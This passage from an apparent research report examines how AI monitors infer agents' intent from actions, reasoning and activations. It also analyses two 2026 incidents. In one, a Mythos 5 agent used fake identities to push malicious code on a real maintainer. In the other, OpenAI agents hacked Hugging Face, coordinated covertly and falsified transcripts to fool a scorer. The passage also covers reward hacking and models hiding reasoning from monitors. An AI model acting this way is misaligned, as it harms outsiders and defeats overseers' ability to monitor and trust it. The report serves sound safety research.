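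A second action that is also ten times more likely under a bad aim would raise the probability to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 91%. This holds only if the actions are independent of each other once the aim is known. If B added the same line to three computers because of one misunderstanding, the second and third edits would add little evidence.

In practice, nobody knows *b* and *g* precisely. If well-meaning agents often make mistakes, *g* is higher and the action is weaker evidence of bad intent, so not knowing how competent an agent is makes its aim harder to infer. An agent trying to avoid suspicion would also choose actions that are common among well-meaning agents, which keeps *b* and *g* close together.

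### An experiment with assigned aims and values

To measure how well observers can infer aims and values from behaviour, researchers need agents whose aims and values they already know. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, created such agents by having a language model play 36 roles. Each role combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems. The belief systems came from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which classifies characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic. In this report's terms, the motivations are close to aims and the belief systems to standing values.

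The agents crossed a grid of 100 rooms containing objects and moral dilemmas. A golden idol was valuable but heavy, so an agent seeking wealth had a reason to take it and one seeking speed had a reason to leave it. In one dilemma, an officer offered the agent power in return for help with corruption. After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 games containing about 1.2 million action sequences. They trained classifiers on 70% of the games and tested them on held-out games. The classifiers received text describing the rooms, the agent's actions and the questions it asked.

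The classifiers identified the motivation with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified the belief system with only 34% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. That accuracy ranged from 23% for lawful neutral agents to 59% for chaotic evil ones.

Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how directly each trait affects behaviour. An agent that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, but one that helps a traveller may do so from duty, compassion or a rule, and the action looks the same. Betrayal and exploitation fit fewer belief systems, which may be why the classifiers recognised evil agents more often than good ones. Raising the share of rooms that tested values from 30% to 81% and including the agents' questions increased the accuracy of an older type of classifier only from 19% to 23%.

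The near-perfect result for inferring motivations from actions came from an easier task than inferring B's aim from the edit. The classifiers had to choose among only four known motivations, and Starace and Soule had designed the objects to separate them. They also kept only games in which the agent's choices scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with its profile. No agent tried to hide its motivation. An investigator of B's edit has no such list of possible aims, and the archive machine was not designed to reveal which aim B had.

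The results also depended on the model playing the roles, Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When Starace and Soule tested the same classifiers, without retraining, on games played by three other models, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivations and 11–22% for belief systems. The classifier labelled 99% of one model's games lawful good. Classifiers trained on each model's own games might do better, but Starace and Soule did not test this.

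Limits on what behaviour reveals may only partly explain the low score for belief systems. Starace and Soule acknowledge that a better classifier might recover more. Some agents may also not have held their assigned values in any useful sense. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil agent power over helpless prisoners, and the agent reported the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring system rated this choice 0.9 for consistency with the agent's profile. Starace and Soule found similar behaviour throughout their data and think it probably comes from Llama's safety training. A classifier that labelled this agent good would have been marked wrong, even though the label fits what the agent did.

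## What the model's reasoning and activations add

Agents A and C receive the same request for a backup, send the same reply and add the same line to the task list, but C wants the copy for itself. If a monitor can find any difference between them, it will be in the reasoning the model writes before it acts or in its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Using either one means trusting something new. A monitor that reads the reasoning relies on the watched model's own account, much as an introspection tool relies on records the guest's kernel keeps. Activations don't involve such an account, but the monitor then relies on somebody having correctly established what they mean.

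### The same cases with and without the reasoning

Researchers measure what written reasoning adds by giving monitors different information about the same cases. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, describes three kinds of monitor that OpenAI uses. An action-only monitor receives the model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A reasoning-only monitor receives the inputs and the chain of thought, and a full-context monitor receives all of these.

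Seeing the model's reasoning can help a monitor a great deal. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues with models that cheated at programming tasks. For two kinds of cheating, monitoring the chain of thought caught 95% of cases, while monitoring only actions and outputs caught 60%.

Reasoning helps a monitor most when the action doesn't show why the model took it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers several times. Some prompts contained a cue that could sway the answer, and monitors did much worse on these tests when they saw only the final answers. In several examples from one model, which may not be typical, more passes led to shorter answers that no longer mentioned the cue, although the reasoning before them still did. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming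 in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that, for agents with a hidden side task, reasoning improved detection when an agent wrote about the task but its tool calls contained no sign of it.

Any such test needs a right answer to mark the monitor against, which is difficult when the monitor has to identify a cause. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI handles this. They give a model the same problem 30 times with an added influence, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. The total effect of the influence is:

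*TE* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the share of runs with the influence in which the model shows the behavior being studied, and *p*₀ is the same share for runs without the influence. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer in 21 of 30 runs with a hint and in 6 of 30 without one. The effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the hint never steers the model away from that answer, it caused about 15 of the 21 wrong answers, and the other 6 would have occurred anyway. So the researchers know roughly how many of the wrong answers the hint caused, but not which ones.

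In samples this small, random variation can look like an effect. In OpenAI's earlier results, the score for detecting deliberate underperformance dropped late in one model's training, as if the model's reasoning had become less revealing. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise. The influence had mostly stopped affecting the model by then, so the monitor was penalized for missing underperformance that had not happened. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether there is an effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor.

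### When the actions are enough

In other experiments, the reasoning adds nothing. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained several versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in programming environments that rewarded cheating. Some versions had first learned rules that forbade gaming a test. All of them then attempted tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so any solution that passed was a cheat. Three Claude models, acting as monitors, read the transcripts of 1,286 cheats with and without the reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2% of honest solutions.

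Seeing the model's reasoning made no difference for the two larger monitors, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It helped Haiku 4.5 catch a larger share of cheats on one set of tasks but a smaller share on the other. A likely explanation is that this kind of cheat is visible in the code, so a monitor that reads code well already has the evidence. The choice of task mattered more. On bugs in real software projects, all three monitors caught fewer cheats by the versions that had learned the rules than by the other versions, but this gap mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks where every version had cheated.

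Ghosh ran Claude models on similar impossible tasks, kept a record of every tool call outside the agents' reach, and compared several detectors on 55 cheats and 202 honest solutions:

| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the record of actions | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Language model reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Language model reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

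The statements in the last row come from reports that Ghosh asked the agents to write, and every agent that cheated admitted it there. Before anyone asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The strong result for statements is therefore little evidence about an agent that would lie when asked. The fixed rules did badly partly because they checked for values copied from the tests, and many agents had cheated without copying any.

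A monitor that judges text can also raise many false alarms. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a monitor with 8 billion parameters flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes in one configuration, and 30% and 26% in another. A smaller monitor flagged about 2% of each. This low rate doesn't necessarily show skill, because a monitor that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms, and only four of the 288 submissions were attempts to exploit the scoring.

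A monitor that sees only actions can fail badly against a capable model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026 by giving it harmful side tasks to complete undetected. According to the institute's summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model succeeded at more than 60% of the side tasks against a weak action-based monitor, whose AUC was below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some. The summary gives no scores for the same monitors with access to the model's reasoning, so it does not show how much the reasoning would have helped.

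The institute found Mythos 5 better at covert side tasks than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's own tests found the opposite. Anthropic thinks the tasks and monitors probably differed too much for the results to match.

### Why written reasoning can be incomplete

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict the behaviour of interest. Guan and colleagues point out that reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. For example, a model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the working. A monitor may also be unable to use the reasoning, either because the relevant information is missing or because it is in a form the monitor can't interpret.

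According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model's reasoning should appear in readable form when a dangerous action requires it, but the text may contain nothing about an action the model can manage without writing anything down. The nightly backup takes one line, so agent C might not need to write out any reasoning to add it.

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could often complete both its main task and a harmful side task with no written reasoning, although its harmful actions were then often less subtle. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside ordinary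 text, so its written reasoning should still be useful to a monitor when a task is too hard to do without such reasoning.

Access to actions does not fully make up for the loss. Monitoring with full context also became less effective at most output lengths, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

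A related worry is that a model might choose what to leave out of its reasoning. Researchers test for this ability by telling a model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, and checking whether it complies. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor performance on such tests as good news. Six months later, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute measured compliance rates of 64% for Mythos 5, 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

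These tests measure what a model can do when instructed, not what it does unprompted. This ability is also not a reliable indicator of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of monitoring.

The reasoning a model writes down may not explain its action. Khursheed and colleagues also trained their models to answer harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. By the end, the models that had learned a rule against causing harm argued it away before 92% of their harmful answers. One called a home-made blade "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same training, gave harmful answers about as often but argued this way before only 34% of them. The arguments therefore don't seem to have been necessary for the behaviour. A monitor can usefully flag such an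 argument as a warning sign but should not assume it was the model's reason for answering.

### How training makes reasoning less informative

Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever a monitor finds talk of cheating in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating still earns a higher score, training favors the second option. Baker and colleagues found that with too much training of this kind, a model learned to hide its intent while still cheating. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI therefore tries not to put strong direct pressure on the chain of thought.

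Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to this kind of pressure in a small fraction of training episodes. When the company checked for damage, it found that Mythos 5 wrote down a known method about as often as other Claude models did on mathematics and physics questions with known solution methods, but was better than Opus 4.8 at controlling its reasoning on instruction. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models and about as easy as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Those comparisons cannot show how much of the difference the errors caused, because the models differ in many other ways.

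A flawed reward can have a similar effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that favoured unwanted behaviour. The models exploited the flaw in at least 59% of coding cases and at least 93% of cases in two other tasks, compared with an average of 5% for models trained normally. Monitors that read the reasoning often missed the exploitation. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two 0-to-1 measures of monitorability by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12. A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained something that predicted the behaviour.

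### Reading activations with a probe

A model's activations might contain information that its text leaves out. Getting access to them is an engineering problem with a plausible solution. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor that could inspect each step of a model's computation, but it does not specify how the program that recognises misbehaviour would work.

The usual tool for that job is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect examples, label each one (as honest or deceptive, say) and record the activations that go with it. Training then finds a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other:

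*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. A standard formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), turns the sum *s* into a probability. Suppose a tiny model has three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, −0.4 and 1.2, and *b* is −1.5. Then *s* = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, and the probability is about 0.75. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

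Someone has to choose the probability at which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but also flags more honest work. Even at the 2% false-alarm rate that Khursheed and colleagues allowed their monitors, 10,000 honest sessions would produce 200 false alarms.

*hacktrace* (2026) uses probes to detect cheating while a model writes code. It compares them with a language model acting as a monitor and with a simple classifier that uses 22 features of the code, such as how many of the tests' expected outputs appear in it. A score of 1 is perfect:

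| Detector | Model could edit the tests | Model could only read the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, while the model writes | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Probe, afterwards | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Language model (Qwen3-8B) as monitor | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Classifier using code features | 0.991 | 0.973 |

The probes did far better than the language model when the tests were editable. But the simple classifier did nearly as well as the probes without using activations, so most of the evidence was already in the code. The probes' main practical advantage is that they can raise an alarm before the code is finished. The language model was nearly perfect in one setting and poor in the other, which shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the setting.

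Activations are more valuable when they reveal something the model did not write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the program that graded it, but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicated that the model sometimes recognised its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. This would be useful evidence of what the model believed about an action, but it would not establish why the model took it, because there are many reasons to knowingly break a rule.

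A probe finds activations that accompany a behaviour, which may not be the ones that cause it. To test for a cause, researchers can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed activations associated with awareness of being graded, Mythos 5 communicated differently in programming tasks.

### Where the labels come from

Training a probe for intent requires examples whose intent is already known. To build one that could distinguish agent A from agent C, researchers would need many cases of agents copying data for themselves and many of agents copying it for their users. If they could reliably sort real cases into those two groups, they could sort A and C the same way and would have much less need for the probe.

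They could label examples by conduct, as *hacktrace* does when it treats certain code as cheating. That works when the goal is to detect the conduct itself. But A and C did the same thing, so both would get the same label, and training would push the probe to ignore any internal difference between them.

Labels based on a model's actions can also be wrong. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh first used the record of actions to decide when the model had falsely claimed to have finished a task. This method labelled nine runs as lies, but in all nine the model had edited a faulty test and said so in its report. A probe trained on those labels would have learned to treat an admission as deception. Ghosh had also planned to analyse the model's activations, but none of the 36 runs contained a hidden failure, so there was nothing to train on.

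Researchers can instead tell a model what to aim for and use the instruction as the label. But the model may not adopt the aim, as happened with the supposedly evil game character that reported a prison warden's abuse. Even if it does, its activations will reflect the instruction as well as the aim. A probe might then detect the instruction to deceive, and miss a model that deceives without being told to.

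A third option is to train a model to have a hidden goal. Jordan Taylor, who works on oversight at the UK AI Security Institute, personally thinks investigators can usually find goals that developers deliberately built in, if the model itself can detect them. Taylor warns that such goals may be harder to find in more capable models. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may also look different inside the model from one that researchers trained in.

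A finished probe is also harder to check than an introspection tool. Researchers could compare the tool's results with the output of `ps` in an uncompromised guest, but no command lists a model's aims. So they can check a probe only against more labelled examples, which may contain the same mistakes as the examples used to train it.

A probe trained on staged deception may fail on real deception, which may not produce similar activations. An introspection tool trained on a clean copy of a guest has the same problem. An alarm from the probe about agent C would mean that C's activations resembled those in the examples labelled deceptive. An investigator would have to know how those examples were made before judging how strongly the resemblance suggests deception.

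## Two incidents of July 2026 and what their records showed

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two cybersecurity tests, one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and one at OpenAI. Investigators had to work out what the agents had done, and why, from whatever records the tests had left. They had no assigned aim to compare the agents' conduct with, because nobody had staged the attacks to study them.

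### The alarm at the AI Security Institute

AISI had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in which they had to find a protected piece of data called a flag. It had allowed them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

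The alert concerned unusual traffic, and using Tor is not itself an attack. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, about three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, so an agent doing the same things without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Staff then searched all 122 runs, which involved seven models, using automated scans and their own reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has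 found no resulting harm.

Much of this activity was visible on GitHub, but GitHub's pages were not a reliable record of it because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code. AISI could still establish what had happened because it had the transcript, which is the agent program's log of the model's text, commands and results. The transcript also linked the fake accounts to a single agent. AISI reports that the agent considered taking on a new identity. GitHub would have shown no trace of this unless the agent had gone through with it.

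The agent's motive was less clear. AISI concluded in August that the agent had acted to complete the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. The mistake does not fully explain the attacks, because agents also went outside the exercise in runs with the right instructions.

AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had believed its targets were fictional. The agent had called them "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. If it believed they were invented, it attacked a real person by mistake.

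### Replaying the attack with different facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a mistake explained the attack by replaying it from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, first changing misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones and then adding up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people.

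They ran the agent 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator with no internet access made up realistic results for the agent's commands, so the agent's actions affected no one. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer, instead of having it continue the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted both preparing and attempting an attack as continuing. When they added a section explicitly telling the agent not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

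If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, it should have attacked less often as the evidence of a real person grew. It didn't, so this belief probably didn't keep the attack going. The sample is small, but if the model's true rate of continuing were below about 89%, a result of 25 out of 25 would occur less than one time in twenty.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons the model gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. One of the most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which supposedly showed that the maintainer was an AI agent. But many human programmers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that a real exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

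Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. It also gave more as an attack went on, although the evidence for a simulation was not getting stronger. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the results of the agent's commands in 25 runs. It rated them as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and as evidence for a link in only one. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the task, though they say that this is difficult to analyse.

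### What the replays leave open about intent

The replays tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had better information about its target, but they did not directly test what the attack was for. To test that under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intent, an observer would guarantee an outcome, such as the agent getting the flag, and check whether the agent still attacked.

One clarification came close to this. According to it, nothing in the exercise would use the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. An agent pursuing only the flag would have had no reason to continue if it accepted this. Mythos 5 continued, but it may not have accepted the statement. The later in these runs the researchers questioned it, the more likely it was to answer that the attack would help with its task.

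There are also several possible reasons the other clarifications had no effect. Mythos 5 may have understood that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. It may have failed to connect that fact with what it was doing, even though it could do so when asked. Or it may not have believed the edited summary, parts of which still treated the attack as the plan.

The second explanation has some support. In runs where the tested models continued the attack, their written reasoning addressed harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A person who knew that a target was real would deserve a different degree of blame from one who never thought about it, but the replays do not show which case applies to Mythos 5.

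The drop to 3 in 25 after an explicit prohibition suggests that the model was not determined to harm the maintainer. But besides the prohibition, the added section contained a reminder that the people were real and an instruction to undo what the agent had already done to them, so the experiment does not show which part caused the drop.

The result also depends partly on what the models were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

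Text that looks like an agent's reasoning may come from another model. In 15% to 45% of the replays that used summarised reasoning, depending on the model, the summary contained a refusal to continue. The original transcript also contained such a refusal. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator could mistake one for a sign that the agent had doubts.

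### The same test on other incidents

Anthropic used similar replays in September to investigate three other incidents, in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

| Model | What it wrote during the incident | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|
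| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it could reach was simulated | Clearer signs of a real internet made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | It attacked significantly less often after clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| An unreleased research model | The internet was a replica; later, that it was real, at which point it stopped | It continued the attack in most replays |

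All three models attacked real systems, but the replays revealed different dispositions. Information about authorisation affected what Opus 4.7 did, while information about its surroundings had little effect on Mythos 5. The research model looks conscientious in its transcript because it stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. The replays suggest that it stopped partly by luck, so a single run can be a poor guide even to how a model usually acts.

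In July, Anthropic said these attacks happened because Claude apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when the investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Its activations gave weak evidence that what it wrote was sometimes more confident than its internal state.

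Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A reader who relied on the reasoning alone would have made the same mistake Anthropic made in July.

Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI incident in October, on the same day as AISI's study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The agent knew the identities were false, since it had invented them. Whether it meant to mislead a real person is harder to establish, because that depends on whether it thought it was dealing with one.

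According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models attack less because they are better trained or because they more often realise they are being tested. AISI ran models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, whose reasoning raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

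Those exercises also show that restraint can be as ambiguous as an attack. When Opus 5 did not go through with an attack, it usually wrote in its reasoning that attacking would be harmful or outside the exercise, whereas Mythos 5 usually mentioned practical obstacles. A record of effects would show no attack in either case, but a model that holds back only because of an obstacle is more likely to attack once the obstacle is gone.

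### OpenAI's agents and the early alerts

OpenAI's network monitoring raised two alerts before its agents attacked anyone outside the company. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could install software packages through a shared service. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was probing the company's research network for open services. Responders traced the probing to the test and found that agents were using the package service to leave messages for one another. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

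The package service failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day. This time, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July with new restrictions. By the next day, agents had set up another message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

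The first two alerts were accurate, but it was hard to judge what they meant. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for vulnerabilities, so probing a network was weak evidence of anything unusual. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents. That describes AISI's test fairly well, but at OpenAI, monitors had detected some of the activity three weeks before the company understood it.

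### What the agents did and what they wanted

The low-level facts are serious whatever the agents' motive. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 workers, the units of Hugging Face's live system that process datasets. They also gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved and reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and about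 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim in the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The order of events supports this over the more obvious explanation, that they wanted to steal the answers. Within about four hours of the board's first message, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, and one had checked the method against a real flag, so they had little need for an answer key.

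They lacked a safe way to use these answers. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the scorer would have accepted the flags. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board concerned ways to fool the scorer or tamper with its evidence. The attack grew out of this work. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's messages and files related to it.

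The agents gave the same explanation in their written reasoning. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to look for solutions to particular tasks, or to get shared equipment or login details. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

Some agents ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. This is some evidence of loyalty to the group, since an agent interested only in its own score would seem to have no reason to do it. The evidence is weaker for agents that had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to see, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them and so had little to lose.

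OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, reporting that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible if agents went to Hugging Face first for solutions and later for information about the scorer. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their evidence about motive is more direct, because they classified the reasons agents gave for joining.

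Their conclusion describes the group, not every agent in it. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work from one coordinating agent, either directly or through others. These agents might have joined mainly because another agent asked them to. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, includes that agent's reasoning, in which it described another agent's actions as malicious.

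### When agents falsify their own transcripts

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. They managed to make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the report, counts more than 96 transcripts with false results of this kind, over 7% of those examined. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice. In one, a command that should have paused finished immediately and returned the wrong text.

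Agents also altered some logs of earlier actions. OpenAI did not use those logs to produce the transcripts, and the investigators found no case of an agent changing the original record. They also found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and focused mainly on an automatic check that did not exist.

The 7% figure counts transcripts that were partly false, so it does not measure how much of the transcripts' content overall was false. It includes only the falsifications that the investigators detected, and the true share could be higher because more careful ones might have passed unnoticed. Every known case was easy to notice, but a search is most likely to find such cases, so this offers limited reassurance that there were no subtler ones.

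The assumption that a transcript shows the command that actually ran proved false. A monitor in the operating system would normally have recorded the real command, but that would not have been enough everywhere. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes, which would expose a monitor inside it to the strong semantic gap. Records kept elsewhere were safer, because an agent changing its own transcript does not change Hugging Face's records or the messages that other agents have already read.

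The falsifications weaken the conclusion about motive less, because it rests on many transcripts and on the separate collection of messages. A few false command results would not change the overall pattern. The agents also wrote openly about cheating and hiding it. An agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to invent such admissions, although it might leave out other motives.

### How far the outside inquiry could go

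Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. This left out the agents' earlier message boards and their later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI supplied the data and invited the investigators back for the third visit after they reported that the data was incomplete. Even then, a small part of the agents' communication and activity was missing.

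OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so other passages are only paraphrased. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but disclose that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and argued that the law should require investigations of serious incidents.

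Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in that time, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They spent roughly $400,000 in free credits for AI services, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, helped by giving them unusually high usage limits. The program that sorted the messages was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined those two categories. Combining them affects the exact percentages more than the main conclusion, because both involve fooling the scorer.

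### Which findings needed more than low-level records

| Finding | Evidence it took | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data left an AISI machine through Tor | Network monitoring | Why the agent sent it |
| Agents had taken control of OpenAI's package service | The service's accounts and settings | What they wanted it for |
| One agent ran several fake accounts on GitHub | The agent's transcript | Whether it thought that it was deceiving a real person |
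| About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Messages and transcripts | How many agents the data missed |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | The order of events, messages and written reasoning | The reasons of individual agents |
| Mythos 5's attack did not depend on its target seeming fictional | Replays with edited facts | Whether it ignored those facts, overlooked them or disbelieved them |

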